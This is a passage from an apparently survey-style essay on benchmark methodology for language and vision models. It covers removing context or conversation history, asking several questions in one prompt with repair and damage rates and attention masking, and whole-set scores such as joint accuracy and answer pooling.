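*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* measured the loss in score on four multiple-choice benchmarks by asking the same questions with and without the context. The benchmarks were QuALITY, RACE, Video-MME, which asks about videos, and MMMU-Pro, which has exam questions with images and ten answer options. The last column of the table roughly corrects for guessing, using the models' mean scores. It subtracts the score expected from guessing (10% on MMMU-Pro and 25% on the others) from A before dividing.

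| Benchmark | Context removed | Mean accuracy with context | Share of accuracy lost | Share lost after correction for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, filtered | passage | 78% | 56% | 83% |
| RACE | passage | 91% | 43% | 59% |
| MMMU-Pro | images | 40% | 35% | 46% |
| Video-MME | video | 62% | 34% | 57% |

The QuALITY figure covers only about half of the original questions, because the researchers first removed those that their screening models could answer without the passage. They didn't filter RACE, because that would have left too few questions per passage. The difference between 56% and 43% is therefore weak evidence of which original benchmark depends more on its passages. The QuALITY average also excludes the three screening models, because the filter guaranteed that they would score low without the passage. The filter still missed some questions that can be answered without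 the passage, since Qwen3-8B, which wasn't used for screening, got 33% of the remaining questions right without it.

MMMU-Pro and Video-MME lose almost the same share before the correction, but not after it. Without the images, models still averaged 26% on MMMU-Pro, far above the 10% expected from guessing.

How much a benchmark depends on its context also varies with the model, though *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* treats this dependence as a property of the benchmark. On RACE, removing the passages lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's score from 96.3% to 67.4%, a relative loss of 30%, and Qwen3-8B's from 86.6% to 47.1%, a relative loss of 46%. Scores on a benchmark may therefore depend less on its passages as models improve. The models answered with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and with more reasoning they might have inferred more from the questions and options.

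The models may have inferred some of the missing context from neighbouring questions, as the SAT students did. When the models had to match several questions to one merged list of options, a format described in a later section, removing the context lowered their scores by 49% on QuALITY, 37% on RACE and 27% on Video-MME. These losses are six or seven points smaller than with ordinary multiple-choice questions. On MMMU-Pro, where the grouped questions share a subject but not an image, the loss was 36%, about the same as with ordinary questions. This comparison is only suggestive, because the merged list makes the questions harder even when the context is present.

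### How the tester removes the context

The wording of the prompt affects how well models score without the context. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the questions from six image and video benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro and Video-MME, without the images or any mention that they were missing. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average, and often described the absent images in detail. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell markedly.

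A prompt that announces the removal can therefore make a benchmark look more dependent on its images than it is. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) uses such prompts. It removes the image, the question text or both, and keeps the answer options and the required reply format unchanged. This design is still useful because a model that picks the right option with neither image nor question is getting the answer from the options themselves.

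*RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built on long real-world conversations, compared prompts with different selections of earlier messages. Changing only the heading above the messages shifted the benchmark's measure of memory use by 10 to 14 points. If a tester deletes a passage together with its heading and instructions, a change in the score may therefore not be due to the passage alone.

Running each question several times helps separate lucky guesses from questions that can be answered without the image. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) gave a model 522 visual tasks without the images, three times each. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 all three times. Many of the questions had two possible answers, so with a single run, lucky guesses would have made some questions look as if they didn't need an image. The wording of one question did give away the answer. It asked what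 recent process had created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and the model correctly answered that it was a flash flood.

Memorization is a harder problem, because a model that learned a QuALITY story in training can still draw on it when the story is removed from the prompt. Yet the same question may be a good test for a model that hasn't seen the story. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the dataset raised accuracy without images, which suggests that the models had learned its patterns or even some of its questions. Learning such patterns can be enough to score well. A small text-only model trained on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark beat the leading image models on held-out questions and outscored radiologists by more than 10%.

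Changing the passage avoids this problem. Suppose the tester rewrites the ferry passage so that Clara swaps with Ada instead of Berit. The right answer for noon changes from Clara to Berit, and a model that relies on memory will still answer Clara.

### Removing earlier turns in CoQA

When a benchmark's questions form a conversation, the tester can keep the passage and remove the earlier questions and answers. The classic example is CoQA, a dataset of 127,000 questions in 8,000 conversations. To build it, Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018) paired crowd workers who saw the same passage. One asked questions, and the other highlighted the relevant words and edited them into a natural answer. In one conversation about a woman's 80th birthday, the questioner asks whether she expected visitors, then "How many?" and then "Who?"

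Reddy and colleagues classified 150 questions by how they relate to the conversation. About 30.5% could be understood without it. Another 49.7% contained an explicit reference such as "he" or "it". The remaining 19.8%, such as "Where?", had no such word but still depended on the conversation.

Reddy and colleagues tested how much history people need by showing new annotators 300 questions of one or two words with different numbers of earlier turns. They also varied the history given to five models on the whole development set, always using reference answers for the earlier turns. The table gives F1 scores for people and for Augmented DrQA, the best model overall.

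| Earlier turns shown | People, 300 very short questions | Augmented DrQA, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 | 62.7 |
| One | 79.8 | 66.8 |
| Two | 85.3 | 67.2 |
| All | 86.4 | 64.5 |

One earlier turn raised the human score by 60 points and the model's by four. The other four models gained between 2.6 and 4.7 points. Reddy and colleagues chose the 300 short questions because they were likely to depend on the history, and many questions in the whole set don't, so these gains don't show that people used the history fifteen times as well as the model.

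The choice of questions probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. If the 19.8% of questions with an unstated reference gained 60 points each and the rest gained nothing, the average would rise by about 12 points. The models may have gained less because they used the history badly, or because they guessed well without it. A model trained on thousands of these conversations can learn what kind of answer usually follows "Where?" and pick a likely place from the passage, while a person who sees only that word may give up.

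Some evidence suggests that the models could use history. When given it, Augmented DrQA scored 70.6 on questions with an unstated reference and 70.9 on those that needed no history, although the first figure is based on only about 30 questions. But its overall score fell when it got the whole conversation instead of two turns, whereas people's scores still rose slightly. Extra turns add information, so the fall suggests that the model handled long histories poorly.

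Qu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *BERT with History Answer Embedding for Conversational Question Answering*, found one such weakness in a later model, their BERT system. It could process only 384 tokens at a time, so each earlier turn placed before the question left less room for the passage. The system did best with one or two earlier turns and got much worse with more. Removing the history from such a system also changes how much of the passage the model processes at once.

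### What the history contributes in QuAC

QuAC should depend more on the conversation history, because the person asking the questions can't see the text. In *QuAC*, Choi, He and colleagues (2018) paired a "student", who saw only a Wikipedia section's title and the article's introduction, with a "teacher", who answered with excerpts from the section. In a sample of 100 questions, 86% needed some context to resolve a reference. Of these, 44% referred to something in the conversation and 61% to the subject of the article, so the title alone may clarify many of them.

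Choi and colleagues' best system scored 51.8 F1 without history, 59.9 with one earlier turn and 60.6 with either two or three. The history it received consisted of the turn number and marks in the passage showing where the earlier answers were, not the earlier questions. These marks can also help the system find the next answer, which usually lies in the same part of the text or an adjacent one. A method that used only the position of the previous answer scored 31.8, compared with 15.7 for choosing a sentence at random. Removing the history may therefore lower the score partly because the system has less information about where the answer is, even if it can interpret the question.

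The results of Qu and colleagues also suggest that the earlier answers matter more than the earlier questions. BERT scored 54.4 without history, 61.8 with the earlier answers and 62.0 with both questions and answers. The earlier answers came from the dataset, so they were always correct.

*On the Robustness of Dialogue History Representation in Conversational Question Answering* (2022) compared six ways of giving a model the conversation history. Earlier researchers had often used different language models, which made their methods hard to compare. This study used the same type of model, Longformer, for all six and measured each method's gain over a version without history. Such a baseline is needed because a larger Longformer with extra training scored 65.6 on QuAC without history, higher than many published systems that used the history.

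With the standard model, the score was 60.4 without history and 65.8 with the earlier turns added to the input. It rose to 69.8 when the model instead received the positions of the earlier answers in the passage and the turn each came from. This method was the best of the six with the full training data but the worst with 1% of it, where it scored lower than using no history. Adding turns to the input helped up to six turns, whereas an earlier BERT study had found no benefit beyond one. Longformer can read much longer inputs than BERT, so the one-turn limit probably came more from the model than from the questions.

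The study also tried conversations in which other systems had given some wrong answers. Adding the turns still raised the score, from 49.9 to 55.3. However, the test kept only questions that the other systems had answered correctly, because only those had a reliable reference answer. The gain may therefore not hold for harder questions.

Later evaluations have often left out a test without the earlier questions and answers. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which used QuAC to test large language models, always supplied at least two earlier questions with their answers, so its scores can't show how much the models' performance depended on them.

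### When one earlier turn is enough

A more recent result resembles the earlier ones from CoQA and QuAC. One task in the 2025 KDD Cup, a data-science competition, involved conversations about photographs, many taken with cameras worn on glasses. In *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that when the earlier answers supplied were correct, one previous turn worked almost as well as the whole conversation. They used only the last turn in their system and won the task. They give no figures for the comparison and note that some questions may need more of the conversation.

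A single earlier turn is more useful to a model when it includes the correct answer. Suppose the ferry conversation continues from "And the noon one?" to "And the evening one?", and the model sees only the noon turn. It can't tell from the noon question what the conversation is about, but the reference answer, "Clara", at least shows that the next answer should be a name. For the pay question, the same answer gives the model the result of all the earlier reasoning. If the model had to rely on its own answer and had wrongly said "Berit", the morning turn might have helped it notice the mistake. The KDD Cup result is therefore weak evidence of how much history a model needs when the conversation contains its own answers.

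In real chats with recent models, the earlier turns matter for many requests. In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini answer the last message of 180 conversations, with and without the preceding turns. In an estimated 44.7% of cases, the two answers differed enough to change what the user would do. The model answered only once in each condition, so some of these differences would also have appeared between two answers to the same full conversation. A judge model's quality scores are more informative. They were 3.80 out of 4 with the full conversation, 3.31 without it and 3.78 with a summary of at most 160 words. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that removing only the model's own replies from real chats often changes little. However, an unchanged average can hide both help and harm, and *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*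 (2026) found both.

### Needing information and combining it

A drop in score after context removal shows that the model needed some of the missing information, but not that it combined information across questions. In one method from the study of history methods, a separate model used the conversation to rewrite each QuAC question so that it made sense on its own. The answering model then received the rewritten question and the passage but no earlier turns. It scored 64.6, which recovers 4.2 of the 5.4 points gained by adding the whole history to the input. Most of that gain could therefore come from clarifying what the question refers to.

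Rewriting doesn't separate the two abilities completely, because the rewriting model could copy an earlier answer into the new question. If it turned the pay question into "How much did Clara earn for the noon crossing?", the answering model would only have to look up the amount, 45 crowns. A reference history can also supply an earlier answer, so a model that fails the pay question alone but passes it after seeing "Clara" has shown that it can use an answer someone else worked out.

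Removing the passage provides even less evidence about combination, because it makes all four ferry questions unanswerable, including the one about the morning, which depends on no other question. To find out whether questions affect each other, the tester has to keep the passage and the wording the same and change only which questions the model answers together.

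## Experiments that ask all the questions in one prompt

When a prompt contains several questions, the model has to keep them apart, answer every one and divide its effort between them. The questions may also help the model, because one can contain a hint for another or draw attention to a detail in the passage. Comparing results when questions are asked together and separately shows only the combined effect of the added difficulty and the help. If the questions are unrelated, they can provide little help with each other, so the comparison mainly measures how much handling several at once hurts performance.

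### Unrelated problems in one prompt

Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *REST*, combined unrelated maths, science or programming problems into one prompt. A problem might suffer just from coming last, so they moved each one through every position. With five problems and three per prompt, for example, the prompts contain problems 1-2-3, 2-3-4, 3-4-5, 4-5-1 and 5-1-2. In general, prompt i with s problems contains

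qᵢ, qᵢ₊₁, …, qᵢ₊ₛ₋₁,

and the list starts again from the beginning when it runs out. A benchmark of N problems gives N prompts, and each problem appears s times, once in each position. The score is the share of right answers over all prompts.

This rule balances the positions in which each problem appears, but not the problems it appears with, since in a long benchmark each problem shares a prompt only with the few near it in the list. The rule also wouldn't work for the ferry set, because "And the noon one?" makes no sense before the morning question.

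Pan and colleagues tested 34 models on seven benchmarks. The table shows five of the benchmarks and two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. R1-7B is a much smaller model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The "together" columns are averages over the prompt sizes listed.

| Benchmark | Problems per prompt | DeepSeek-R1 alone | DeepSeek-R1 together | R1-7B alone | R1-7B together |
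|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 3, 6, 9, 12 | 96.2% | 96.2% | 89.5% | 89.1% |
| MATH500, harder maths | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 97.0% | 92.1% | 93.0% | 66.8% |
| AIME24, competition maths | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 81.7% | 52.5% | 54.2% | 16.5% |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 70.2% | 64.6% | 51.0% | 31.7% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 63.4% | 40.8% | 37.6% | 2.9% |

Both models' scores barely fell when they were given a dozen school problems at once, but fell a lot on competition maths and programming. Difficulty doesn't fully explain such drops. Nemotron-Nano-8B fell from 91% to 19% with twelve GSM8K problems per prompt, but scored 82% with nine of the harder MATH500 problems.

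Models lose some points for reasons that have little to do with solving problems. On AIME24, DeepSeek-R1 often answered the first problem and left out others. Smaller models got stuck repeating a phrase or hit the limit on reply length. Raising this limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens made almost no difference for the two models Pan and colleagues checked. The grading program also missed some answers. When a language model extracted the answers instead, R1-7B's score on MATH500 with several problems per prompt rose from 66.8% to 70.6%.

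Accuracy also seems to depend on how a model divides its effort among the problems. It was highest for the first problem in a prompt and tended to decline after that, and models did better when the problems ran from easy to hard than from hard to easy. R1-7B did much of its reasoning on the first problem. A version trained to reason more briefly scored lower on MATH500 with one problem per prompt (88.2% against 93.0%) but much higher with nine (66.0% against 49.4%).

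Pan and colleagues recommend the method as a way to make old benchmarks useful again, because it separates models that score almost the same when questions are asked one at a time. On MATH500, R1-7B trails a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family by 1.6 points when the problems are asked one at a time and by 22 points when they are asked together. But the larger gap partly reflects skills such as finishing a list and dividing effort among the problems, so it doesn't measure mathematical ability alone.

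Combining questions in one prompt reduces accuracy less on simpler tasks. Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs with Multiple Problems at once*, built 53,100 prompts from 18 existing benchmarks and tested 13 models, most of them from 2023 and 2024. Seven of the models classified short texts, for example by judging whether a film review was positive. Their average accuracy was 75.5% with one text per prompt and 72.3% with 3 to 100. Their mistakes were not clearly concentrated early or late in the list, unlike mistakes on the harder problems that Pan and colleagues used.

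On reasoning problems, Wang and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 70B. Both did about as well with several problems from one benchmark in a prompt as with one at a time. When each problem in the prompt came from a different benchmark, accuracy was lower than expected from the single-problem scores in 81.7% of comparisons, by an average of 13.5 points. In the other comparisons, it was 2.9 points higher than expected. Switching between kinds of problem therefore seems to reduce accuracy more than adding problems does, although the mixed prompts also required different answer formats, such as yes or no, a letter and a number.

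Another of their experiments is close to a shared-context question set. The models received a numbered list of texts and had to give the numbers of the texts in each class. Accuracy was 19.9 points higher when a single prompt asked about all the classes than when each prompt had the whole list but asked about only one class, such as the positive reviews. Each text belongs to exactly one class, so the answers constrain each other, like the names of the three sisters in the ferry set. The models more often put a text in two classes or in none when asked about one class at a time, and both counted as errors. With a single prompt, they could take account of the classes they had already filled, but accuracy was still 12.1 points lower than when they labelled the texts in order.

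### Related questions in one message

In *Compound-QA*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) studied related questions asked together. They had GPT-4o write 1,500 compound questions based on existing datasets, and three people checked them. One example asks why online learning has spread so quickly and then, "based on these main reasons", what effects it has had, so the second part depends on the answer to the first.

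To measure how much combining the parts lowers answer quality, Hou and colleagues split the compound questions and gave two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and InternLM 2.5 7B, one part per turn. A judge model compared each answer with a reference answer written by GPT-4o. Both models did substantially worse when they answered all the parts in one reply. The drop was generally smallest for questions whose parts were largely independent.

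In the turn-by-turn version the models could still see the earlier parts, so the experiment doesn't show how they would do on each part alone. The answers in the combined replies were also much shorter, and the judge rated completeness as well as correctness, so a model may lose points for writing three short paragraphs instead of three long replies, even if they are just as accurate. But Hou and colleagues also found that models left out parts of the question and blended closely related parts into one answer, and these errors do point to real interference.

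They also moved independent parts between the beginning, middle and end of the message. InternLM's average win rate was about 50% at either end and 45% in the middle. LLaMA's three averages were within about one point of each other.

### Repair and damage

All these comparisons report averages, and an average can stay the same while many individual answers change. Suppose a model answers 100 questions alone and then the same questions together, with these made-up results:

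| | Right together | Wrong together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Wrong alone | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Accuracy is 70% both times, although 20 answers have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Read Together, Answer Apart*, use two rates to describe such changes. The *repair rate* is the share of questions answered wrongly alone that the model answers correctly together, here 10 of 30, or 33%. The *damage rate* is the share of questions answered correctly alone that it gets wrong together, here 10 of 70, or 14%. If A is the accuracy alone,

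change in accuracy = (1 − A) × repair rate − A × damage rate.

If a model is right half the time, its accuracy stays the same when its repair rate equals its damage rate. A model that is right three quarters of the time needs a repair rate three times its damage rate to keep the same accuracy, because it has three right answers to lose for every wrong one it can fix.

Guo and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models, which take both images and text as input and ranged from 1 to 35 billion parameters. The models answered 1,597 short questions about 100 photographs from the Densely Captioned Images (DCI) collection, with up to 16 questions per photograph. Most questions were about a detail of something in a particular part of the picture, such as the object's colour or position. Each question appeared once alone and once in a numbered list with the others about the same photograph. The wording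 and instructions were the same both times. The models answered without extended reasoning and always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling could not change the answers.

Asking together repaired between 15.4% and 29.8% of a model's errors. Damage ranged from 30.8% in one of the weakest models to 4.7% in the strongest. The overall change in accuracy ran from −12.0 to +6.3 points. Five of the models show how the rates combine:

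| Model | Accuracy alone | Repair rate | Damage rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-4.6 | 43.9% | 24.8% | 30.8% | +0.4 points |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 53.4% | 29.8% | 14.3% | +6.3 points |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.5% | 16.8% | 29.2% | −12.0 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 75.2% | 24.6% | 7.6% | +0.4 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 76.8% | 20.3% | 4.7% | +1.1 points |

The averages for MiniCPM-V-4.6 and Qwen3.6-27B both rose by 0.4 points, but by the formula, about 27% of MiniCPM's answers changed between right and wrong, compared with 12% of Qwen's. More able models tended to have lower damage rates, but there were exceptions. InternVL3-8B scored in the middle of the range when questions were asked alone and had one of the highest damage rates.

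### Does the content of the other questions matter?

An answer can be repaired without help from another question. If a model gives similar probabilities to "green" and "blue", almost any change to the prompt may tip it towards the right colour. Guo and colleagues therefore replaced the earlier questions with others of the same length, but kept the photograph and the final question the same. One set of replacements consisted of arithmetic and word tasks that needed no image, and the other of questions about a different photograph, which the model was not shown.

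| Earlier questions | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|
| About the same photograph | 22.3% | 14.4% |
| Text-only tasks | 15.7% | 15.6% |
| About another photograph | 13.7% | 28.3% |

All 22 models repaired more errors after questions about the same photograph than after text-only tasks. The gap grew from questions 2–5 to questions 11–16, as the repair rate rose from 20.3% to 23.9% after same-photograph questions and fell from 17.3% to 14.5% after text-only tasks. Overall, the models still made about 70% as many repairs after text-only tasks, so most of the repair rate doesn't depend on the other questions being about the same photograph.

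Questions about another photograph may do so much damage because every prompt in this part of the study told the models to answer "N/A" if they couldn't answer a question. After several questions about objects missing from the picture, a model may give that reply too often.

An earlier question might help only because it concerns the same object. To check this, Guo and colleagues looked at questions about parts of the photograph that no earlier question had covered. The repair rate was 20.9%, compared with 15.0% after text-only tasks. But an earlier question can also contain information about the rest of the scene. For example, "What colour is the umbrella beside the boat?" reveals that there is a boat, which may help with a later question about the harbour.

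The next experiment tried to separate the effect of such verbal hints from the use of the image. It relied on attention, the mechanism by which a language model's internal representation of one token draws on other tokens. In these prompts, the image comes first, followed by the instructions, all the questions and then the answers. The tokens of question 5 can draw on the image and on questions 1–4, but not on question 6. The image tokens cannot draw on any question. If earlier questions help the model use the image, they must do so through their own tokens, which have already drawn on the image.

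Guo and colleagues blocked this route in the 14 models that allowed it. The earlier questions no longer received information from the image, but the later question still had access to their words and direct access to the image. Accuracy fell in all 14 models, by 1.77 points overall. The loss grew from 1.06 points for questions 2–5 to 2.56 points for questions 11–16, as expected if information about the scene builds up from question to question. On WebUI, a set of webpage screenshots, the loss from the same intervention was 2.9 points.

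Measurements of attention fit this explanation. When the other questions were present, a question's last token attended more to the relevant part of the photograph, relative to other areas of the same size. This ratio was between 1.01 and 1.55 times its value when the question stood alone. Blocking lowered the ratio in every model, though only from 1.55 to 1.53 times that value in Gemma-4-E2B. Text-only questions also raised the ratio in all four Gemma models, so sharper attention does not always mean that questions about the same scene helped.

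Blocking might also lower accuracy because it puts the model in a state that didn't occur in training. To test this, Guo and colleagues blocked the route in only a few neighbouring layers at a time. In the most sensitive group of layers, this undid between 14% and 34% of a sample of repaired answers, but at most 6% of answers that had been right whether the questions were asked alone or together. The difference makes general disruption a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because answers that were right both times are probably harder to disrupt.

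The effect is also modest. Blocking the route in all layers undid 368 of 1,494 repaired answers, about a quarter. The other repairs must have come from verbal hints, chance changes in uncertain answers, or something else the experiment left in place.

### Reading together and answering separately

If the other questions help while the model is reading the prompt, the damage might arise later, when it writes the answers. Question 1 can test this because the photograph's other questions come after it and so can't affect how the model reads it. But the model writes answer 1 after reading the whole list, when it can draw on all the questions. Of the 1,384 answers to question 1 across the 14 models, asking the questions together changed 127 from right to wrong and 53 from wrong to right.

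Guo and colleagues therefore changed the answering stage. The model still reads all the questions together, but when it writes an answer, a mask blocks attention to every question except the one being answered. The image and the model's earlier answers remain available. The method also renumbers the answer's position so that it directly follows its own question, and it needs no training. In the ferry set, the answer to "And the noon one?" could no longer draw directly on the morning question, but it could still use what the model took from that question while reading.

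With the mask, damaged answers to question 1 fell from 127 to 61, and repairs fell from 53 to 24. For the later questions, damaged answers fell from 1,901 to 1,625, and repairs rose slightly, from 1,408 to 1,494. The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models on DCI and three other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions per image | Alone | Together | Together with mask | Models the mask improved |
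|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI, photographs | up to 16 | 62.8% | 60.2% | 62.0% | 12 of 14 |
| WebUI, webpages | 10 | 72.6% | 67.3% | 69.6% | 10 of 14 |
| FinTabNet, financial tables | 20 | 46.9% | 46.6% | 46.3% | 8 of 14 |
| GQA, photographs | 5 | 64.3% | 64.4% | 64.4% | 5 of 14 |

The gain on DCI, up to 4.71 points for a single model, held on average when the questions were asked in two other random orders. The mask helped most where asking the questions together had lowered accuracy most. For example, InternVL3-8B gained 11.4 points on WebUI but remained 15 points below its score when the questions were asked separately. With only five questions per photograph, asking them together did almost no harm, so the mask had little to correct. The mask did worst with Gemma-4-E2B on the financial tables, lowering accuracy from 45.3% to 32.8%. Guo and colleagues leave the explanation for this drop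 to future work.

On average, asking each question alone still gave the best results on DCI, WebUI and FinTabNet. Even with the mask, more answers to the later DCI questions got worse than got better (1,625 against 1,494). The blocking experiment suggests that earlier questions help a model find things in the image, but the longer prompt and the earlier answers seem to hurt slightly more than those questions help.

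Part of the remaining loss in accuracy may come from the mask itself. A masked answer to question 1 is based on the same image, instructions and question as an answer given alone, so the two should nearly always agree. Yet 85 of the 1,384 pairs differed in correctness, and in most of those the masked answer was the wrong one. Technical changes such as the new position numbers may change some answers.

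*Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering* (2026) goes further and also separates the questions while the model reads them. The questions share one prompt, but the model processes each without access to the others and writes the answers in parallel. The aim is to get the same answers as asking each question alone, without processing the shared context again each time. The method gains speed but loses any help the model could get from the other questions. Researchers could also use it as a baseline. With the same prompt text, they could compare accuracy when questions are separated throughout, only during answering, or never. Any difference would come from what the model could draw on at each stage.

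### What remains untested

Guo and colleagues used only models with downloadable weights, because they needed to alter the models' inner workings. These models also answered without extended reasoning. A model that reasons in writing before each answer can go back to the image for every question, which might reduce the damage, or it might neglect the later questions, as some of Pan and colleagues' models did. Pan and colleagues gave their reasoning models unrelated problems, so their results don't show whether related questions would have helped.

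The mechanism has not been shown for text passages either. A passage also comes before its questions in the prompt, so the tokens of an earlier question could carry information from it in the same way. But in these experiments the earlier questions seem to help largely by locating an object in a crowded scene, and a short passage like the ferry text poses no such difficulty. Each DCI question could also be answered on its own, unlike the pay question and many parts of the olympiad problems in a later section, which need an earlier answer as an input.

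Some benchmarks already ask questions about a text together, for practical reasons. *UNICBench* (Rong, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models count things in images, documents and audio. The document part has 5,888 questions on 872 texts, or about seven per text, and the model gets all the questions on a text in one prompt because this is faster. It must reply with only comma-separated numbers. Rong and colleagues consider the comparison between models fair because all of them get the same treatment, but this treatment can lower one model's score far more than another's, as it did for R1-7B and its larger version on MATH500. A model that skips one answer in the list may also shift all the later ones to the wrong question.

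The UNICBench results include no scores for the same questions asked alone, so a low score could reflect poor counting or difficulty answering a list of questions in one prompt. Asking a random sample of the questions alone, then counting how many answers change from wrong to right and from right to wrong, would help to tell these apart without running the whole benchmark twice.

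## Experiments that score or answer the set as a whole

Researchers use scores for whole question sets, such as the all-correct rate, to test whether a model's understanding holds across questions. But these scores also fall as the number of questions grows, simply because the model has more chances to make a mistake.

### Joint accuracy

Some of the best-known whole-set scores come from tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a program to generate stories about five characters who enter a room, move an object between containers and leave one after another. Each story has five multiple-choice questions. The simplest asks where the object really is, and the next asks where one character thinks it is. The hardest asks where one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks it is.

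Yinghui He and colleagues scored the answers by joint accuracy, a measure adapted from earlier work. A question counts as correct only if the model also answers every simpler question on the same story correctly. The idea is that you have to work out what Sally believes before you can work out what Anne thinks Sally believes, so a model that gets only the harder question right probably did so by luck.

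In June 2023, GPT-4 answered just under 60% of all the questions correctly. Its joint accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the simplest question to nearly zero on the hardest. Part of this fall is automatic, because each harder question adds another answer that must be correct, so joint accuracy can never rise from one level to the next. At the last level, it equals the all-correct rate for the story.

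Joint accuracy can also give a model credit for a lucky repetition. In 59.8% of its answers to the hardest question, GPT-4 named the same container as in its answer about what a single character thinks, but the correct answers to these two questions matched in only 22.2% of stories. When they do match, a model that gets the easier question right and repeats its answer gets credit for both. Stories in which every question has a different answer would avoid this.

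### The all-questions score in FANToM

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations that characters leave and rejoin. In one, Kailey goes to get coffee while the others discuss Linda's new golden retriever. The questions cover what breed Kailey would think the dog is, who knows the breed, and whether David or Sally knows it. The model receives each question separately, along with the conversation. The strictest score gives credit only if the model correctly answers all six types of question about one piece of information. Another version leaves out the free-response question about a character's belief, to allow a comparison with people.

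On this second version, people scored 87.5%. GPT-4 scored 26.6% in June 2023 and 14.8% that October, even when prompted to reason step by step. Kim and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Flan-T5 XL, on other FANToM conversations. It scored 53.7%, although it was about as accurate as people on individual question types.

The comparison favours the people. They answered only 32 sets, and Kim and colleagues didn't ask them the yes-or-no questions about each character, which seemed redundant because they had already listed everyone who knew the breed. These questions were not redundant for the models, since the June version of GPT-4, using step-by-step reasoning, gave consistent answers about what a character knew in only 73% of cases.

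More recent models do better, but the published figures measure different things. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) compared results other researchers had reported for several benchmarks. Models trained to reason at length before answering had their clearest lead on FANToM, where they got credit only for answering every question of one type on a story correctly. De Haan and colleagues suggest that this rule magnifies the inconsistency of the other models, but they did not test this. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) reports up to 97.53% on 324 FANToM belief questions for a method called RecToM. This figure scores each question separately and covers only belief questions, so it can't be compared with GPT-4's 26.6%.

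### What independent mistakes would produce

If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, its expected all-correct rate on sets of N questions is

all-correct rate = p^N.

This product rule gives a baseline for judging whether an all-correct rate is surprisingly low. In *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave visual tests from a 1976 psychological test battery to 39 models that accept images. In the card rotation test, a model makes eight yes-or-no judgments about one card and gets credit only if all eight are right. Guessing would succeed on all eight 0.4% of the time.

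GPT-5.5 made 88.12% of the individual judgments correctly but got credit for only 50% of the cards, because credit required all eight judgments on a card to be correct. This is still better than the 36% that independent mistakes would predict (0.8812 to the eighth power). A low all-correct rate alone is therefore not evidence that a model applies an idea such as rotation inconsistently, or that it fails to see how the questions belong together. The rate can still show a gap in performance, since university students got credit for 83.3% of the cards they saw under the same rule.

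Huang and colleagues take the difference between 50% and 36% as a sign that the eight judgments draw on one ability. The evidence is weak because the test has only 20 cards. GPT-5.5 got 10 of them completely right, where the product rule predicts about 7. Even if the product rule were true, chance would produce 10 or more about 15% of the time.

Their figure classification test gives a stronger result. The model has to find the rule behind some groups of figures, then sort eight new figures by that rule. GPT-5.5 sorted 82.14% of the figures correctly, so the product rule predicts that it would sort all eight correctly in 21% of sets. It did so in 39% of them (11 of 28), and independent mistakes would produce a rate at least that high only about 2% of the time. Some grouping of mistakes is expected, because all eight answers depend on the same rule and a model that misses it will get several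 wrong.

A model can also exceed the product rule's prediction when its mistakes are independent. Suppose it answers every question correctly on half of the passages and 80% of questions correctly on the other half, with independent mistakes. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so the product rule predicts that it will answer all the questions correctly in 59% of five-question sets. The actual figure is 66%, the average of 100% and 33%. Like the clustered standard error, the comparison reflects any tendency for correct answers to fall on the same passages, including one caused by differences in difficulty.

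Dependence can lower the all-correct rate too. In three of the tests that Huang and colleagues adapted, the model judges a statement such as "figure A matches figure B", its negation, and both again with the figures swapped. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B gave the same reply to a statement and its negation every time, so it got half of the answers right but never a whole set. Its all-correct rate was 0%, below the 6.25% expected from guessing.

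Huang and colleagues also measured contradictions directly, by counting how often a model gives the same reply to a statement and its negation. Random guessing would do this in 50% of pairs. GPT-5.5 did it in 5–9% of pairs, depending on the test, and Gemini-2.5-Pro in 85–90%. This measure needs no answer key, and unlike the all-correct rate, it doesn't automatically fall as a set gets longer.

### How answer pooling works

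*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* proposes answer pooling, which, unlike all-correct scoring, changes the options the model chooses from. Two questions on the ferry passage show how it works.

| Question | Right answer | Wrong options |
|---|---|---|
| How much did the noon crossing pay? | 45 crowns | 30 crowns, 90 crowns |
| How much did the evening crossing pay? | 60 crowns | 25 crowns, 100 crowns |

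In the ordinary format, the model sees each question separately, with its own three options. To pool the answers, the tester puts both questions in one prompt, merges their options into a shuffled list of six, and tells the model to assign a different option to each question.

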